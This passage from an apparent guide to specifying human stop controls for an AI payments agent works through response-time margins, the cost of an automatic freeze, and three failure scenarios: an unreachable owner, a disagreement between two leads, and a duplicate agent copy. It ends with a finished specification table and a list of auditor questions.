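A two-minute margin is too small. An overrun of just over 5% would lose the batch, and a forgotten password could cause that much delay. The factor of two that US nuclear regulators used as an illustration would require 76 minutes after the alarm, so the hold would have to last 81 minutes.

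The team might object that 38 minutes is already pessimistic. Suppose each planning value is a 95th percentile. Adding these values generally overstates the 95th percentile of the total, because the steps seldom all run late on the same alarm. For example, suppose the steps take 7, 6, 3, 6 and 1 minutes on average, or 23 in all. The planning values exceed these averages by 5, 4, 2, 4 and 0 minutes. If the delays are independent and follow bell curves, the 95th percentile of the total is:

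23 + √(5² + 4² + 2² + 4² + 0²) = 23 + 7.8 ≈ 31 minutes

The margin would then be nine minutes instead of two. Mathematicians have studied the same problem in finance, where the "value at risk" of a portfolio is a percentile of its possible losses. *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)* (2025) states that for normal and other elliptical distributions, the percentile of a total cannot exceed the sum of the separate percentiles. The two are equal when the components always rise and fall together, a case that *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform* (2025) also covers. That case is plausible at three in the morning, because an owner who is slow to wake is probably also slow to understand the alarm.

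Rare, long delays can even make the sum too low. Suppose two steps normally take no time, but each has an independent 4% chance of a one-hour lockout. Each step's 95th percentile is zero, and so is their sum. But at least one lockout occurs in 1 − 0.96² = 7.8% of responses, so the 95th percentile of the total is at least an hour. The company should therefore keep the 38-minute figure until drills have timed the whole response from alarm to suspension.

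### A longer hold or an automatic freeze

The team can extend the hold to 60 minutes, or keep it at 45 and have software freeze the batch as soon as the alarm sounds.

| | 45-minute hold | 60-minute hold | 45-minute hold with automatic freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available after the alarm | 40 minutes | 55 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Reach time | 38 minutes | 38 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time margin | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 39 minutes |
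| Latest alarm that can save the batch | Minute 7 | Minute 22 | Minute 44 |
| Extra late charges | – | €2,000 a year | €400 a year |
| Cost to build and test | – | None | €5,000 |

The longer hold delays every batch by 15 minutes. This usually does no harm, but a batch that misses the bank's cut-off for same-day processing goes out a day late. If the cut-off is 16:00, the agent has to queue its batch by 15:00 instead of 15:15. Suppose five batches a year are queued between those times and ten suppliers in each batch charge a €40 late fee. The longer hold then costs 5 × 10 × €40 = €2,000 a year.

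The freeze delays a good batch only if people take more than 40 minutes to clear a false alarm, because the hold would have kept the batch in the queue until then anyway. Suppose there are 50 false alarms a year, two take longer than that to clear, and one of those two batches misses the cut-off. The cost is €400 a year.

If we count only late charges, the freeze would take about three years to recover its €5,000. It also prevents losses when people respond very late. Suppose one batch a year is a complete duplicate, 2% of responses take more than 55 minutes, and suppliers never return 5% of the money. The 60-minute hold would then lose an average of 0.02 × 0.05 × €1.4 million = €1,400 a year more than the freeze, which shortens the payback to about 20 months. These inputs are guesses, and the company should replace them with figures from its own records.

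The row on late alarms shows a clearer advantage for the freeze. If the alarm sounds 30 minutes after the agent queues a batch, a 38-minute response would finish after the 60-minute hold ends, but software can still freeze the batch. The team chooses the freeze and writes it into the "permitted action" line, leaving the other lines unchanged.

### The owner is asleep

The agent queues a batch at 02:00. The alarm sounds at 02:05, and the software freezes the batch by 02:06. The finance lead's phone is on silent. At 02:17 the alarm system calls the security lead, whose phone is charging in another room.

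The specification contradicts itself about what happens when the hold ends at 02:45. The "permitted action" line requires the software to keep the batch frozen, while the "default on silence" line requires the software to send it. The outcome depends on which line the programmer implemented last.

The default fails, so the amended line reads: "If nobody answers, the batch stays frozen until a named person releases it. The alarm system calls both leads and the chief operating officer every 15 minutes."

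The longer wait does little harm at this hour. An ordinary SEPA transfer must reach the supplier's bank within one banking business day after the paying bank receives it, so a batch released at 08:00 will normally have the same deadline as one released at 02:45. If the alarm sounds early on a Saturday, a freeze may cause no delay until Monday.

The scenario also shows that without the freeze, the original plan left no margin, even without a dispute. If the security lead had answered at 02:29, 12 minutes after the call, and then taken the planned 10 minutes to understand the alarm, 5 to decide and 1 to suspend, the suspension would have taken effect at 02:45, just as the batch was leaving.

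### The two leads disagree

On another day, the agent queues a batch at 10:00, and the alarm at 10:05 flags two payments to suppliers whose account details changed the day before. The finance lead recognises both suppliers and wants to pay, but the security lead has seen forged change-of-account letters and wants somebody to phone the suppliers first. By 10:32 they are deadlocked.

The draft requires both leads to agree to *suspend* a batch, so the finance lead can argue that the freeze is unauthorized and lift it. If the chief operating officer then takes 14 minutes to answer instead of 10, the ruling comes at 10:46, a minute after the batch has gone out.

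The "if the leads differ" line fails because the team wrote it for a person who wanted to stop the payments, and the software has already stopped them. The amended line reads, "Both leads must agree to lift a freeze. If they differ, the freeze stands until the chief operating officer rules." If a ruling to pay arrives by 10:42, the software can lift the freeze by 10:43, and the batch leaves on time.

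A late ruling should not delay the 168 undisputed payments, so the team adds a rule that the leads may release any payments they agree on. The two disputed payments are worth about €16,400, and paying them late would cost €80. Holding them is cheaper if the chance of fraud exceeds 80 ÷ 16,400, or about 0.5%. If the company could recover 61% of the money, the threshold would still be only about 1.3%. The chance of fraud is probably higher than that when an account has recently changed and a security lead then objects.

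### A second agent has already sent part of the batch

In the third scenario, the hosting platform wrongly marks the agent as crashed at 10:02 and starts a second copy. The copy finds the same 170 invoices and starts paying them, at 20 a minute, through an older bank connection that has no hold. At 10:05, after 60 payments, the alarm reports repeated invoice numbers.

The software freezes the first agent's queue by 10:06. The screen shows 170 frozen payments, and the queue meets the draft's definition of the safe state, "no payment can leave the agent's queue". Meanwhile, the copy keeps paying and finishes the batch at about 10:10, several minutes before the finance lead answers the phone.

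The "safe state" line fails because it describes one agent's queue instead of every route to the bank. The team closes the old connection and sends all supplier payments through one payment gateway. This gateway is a program outside the agents that holds the only bank credential and enforces the hold. The new safe state is "No agent or copy can send a supplier payment by any route. Payroll continues." The freeze must act on the gateway too, so the team also changes the "permitted action" line.

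Suppose the company had been able to block both routes by 10:06 but had not yet given the old connection a hold. The copy would have sent 80 payments, worth about €660,000. Those payments would be correct, since each supplier would have been paid once. But 170 payments would still be in the first queue. Under the draft's restart rule, the finance lead could shut down the copy, conclude that the fault is gone and release the whole batch, paying 80 suppliers twice.

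Under the amended restart rule, the finance lead must compare the frozen batch with the bank's list of accepted payments and remove every invoice already paid. The security lead checks the result. If the bank's list is incomplete, the unresolved payments stay frozen.

The team should also not ask the bank to recall all 80 payments. A successful recall would leave suppliers unpaid, and the bank cannot recall the same payment twice. If some of the 80 are wrong, the finance lead should identify them first and then call the bank immediately, because an early recall may still cancel an ordinary transfer before it settles. The "reversible states" line should therefore drop "sent", although the company can keep recall instructions as a last resort.

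### The finished specification

| Field | Finished text |
|---|---|
| Owner and deputy | The finance lead on call must respond. If there is no answer within 12 minutes, the duty passes to the security lead on call. |
| Trigger | The alarm reports a repeated invoice number or a supplier account changed in the past seven days. |
| Permitted action | The gateway freezes all supplier payments at the alarm. Either lead may also freeze them at any time. |
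| Reversible states | Drafted, and queued under the 45-minute hold. The company does not rely on recalling sent payments. |
| Safe state | No agent or copy can send a supplier payment by any route. Payroll continues. |
| If the finance and security leads differ | The freeze stands until the chief operating officer rules, with a target of 10 minutes. The leads may release payments they agree on. |
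| Default on silence | Payments stay frozen. The alarm system calls both leads and the chief operating officer every 15 minutes. |
| Restart rule | An engineer identifies the cause. The finance lead removes invoices that the bank has already accepted, and the security lead checks the result. |
| Reach time | At most 1 minute from the alarm until no supplier payment can leave the gateway. |

The 37 minutes it takes to reach the owner, understand, decide and arbitrate no longer count towards the reach time. Those minutes, plus one to lift the freeze, now determine only whether a good batch leaves on time.

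The gateway needs the rules in this table in a form that software can enforce. *Policy Cards* (2025) describes such a format and applies it to a retail bank's payments agent. Each rule in that example links to evidence, such as a risk score or an escalation number, so an auditor can trace the decision. The company could similarly require the gateway to store the alarm number, the names of both leads and the bank's list before it accepts a command to lift a freeze.

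### Questions for rejecting a specification

An auditor should reject a specification if the company cannot produce evidence for its answer to any of these questions:

1. Can the owner stop the system now, with their own login, while the auditor watches?
2. How late can the alarm sound and still leave a positive time margin, and how late has it sounded in tests?
3. What will the system have done by morning if nobody answers the phone tonight?
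4. While two people disagree, does the system stay in a safe state or move towards the loss?
5. Which other agents, copies, connections or credentials could cause the same harm after the stop?
6. For each state that the company calls reversible, whose consent does it need, and has anyone performed the reversal?
7. What outside record confirms that the system has reached its safe state?
8. What will a restart repeat, and who compares it with what has already happened?
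9. Do any two lines give the system opposite instructions?
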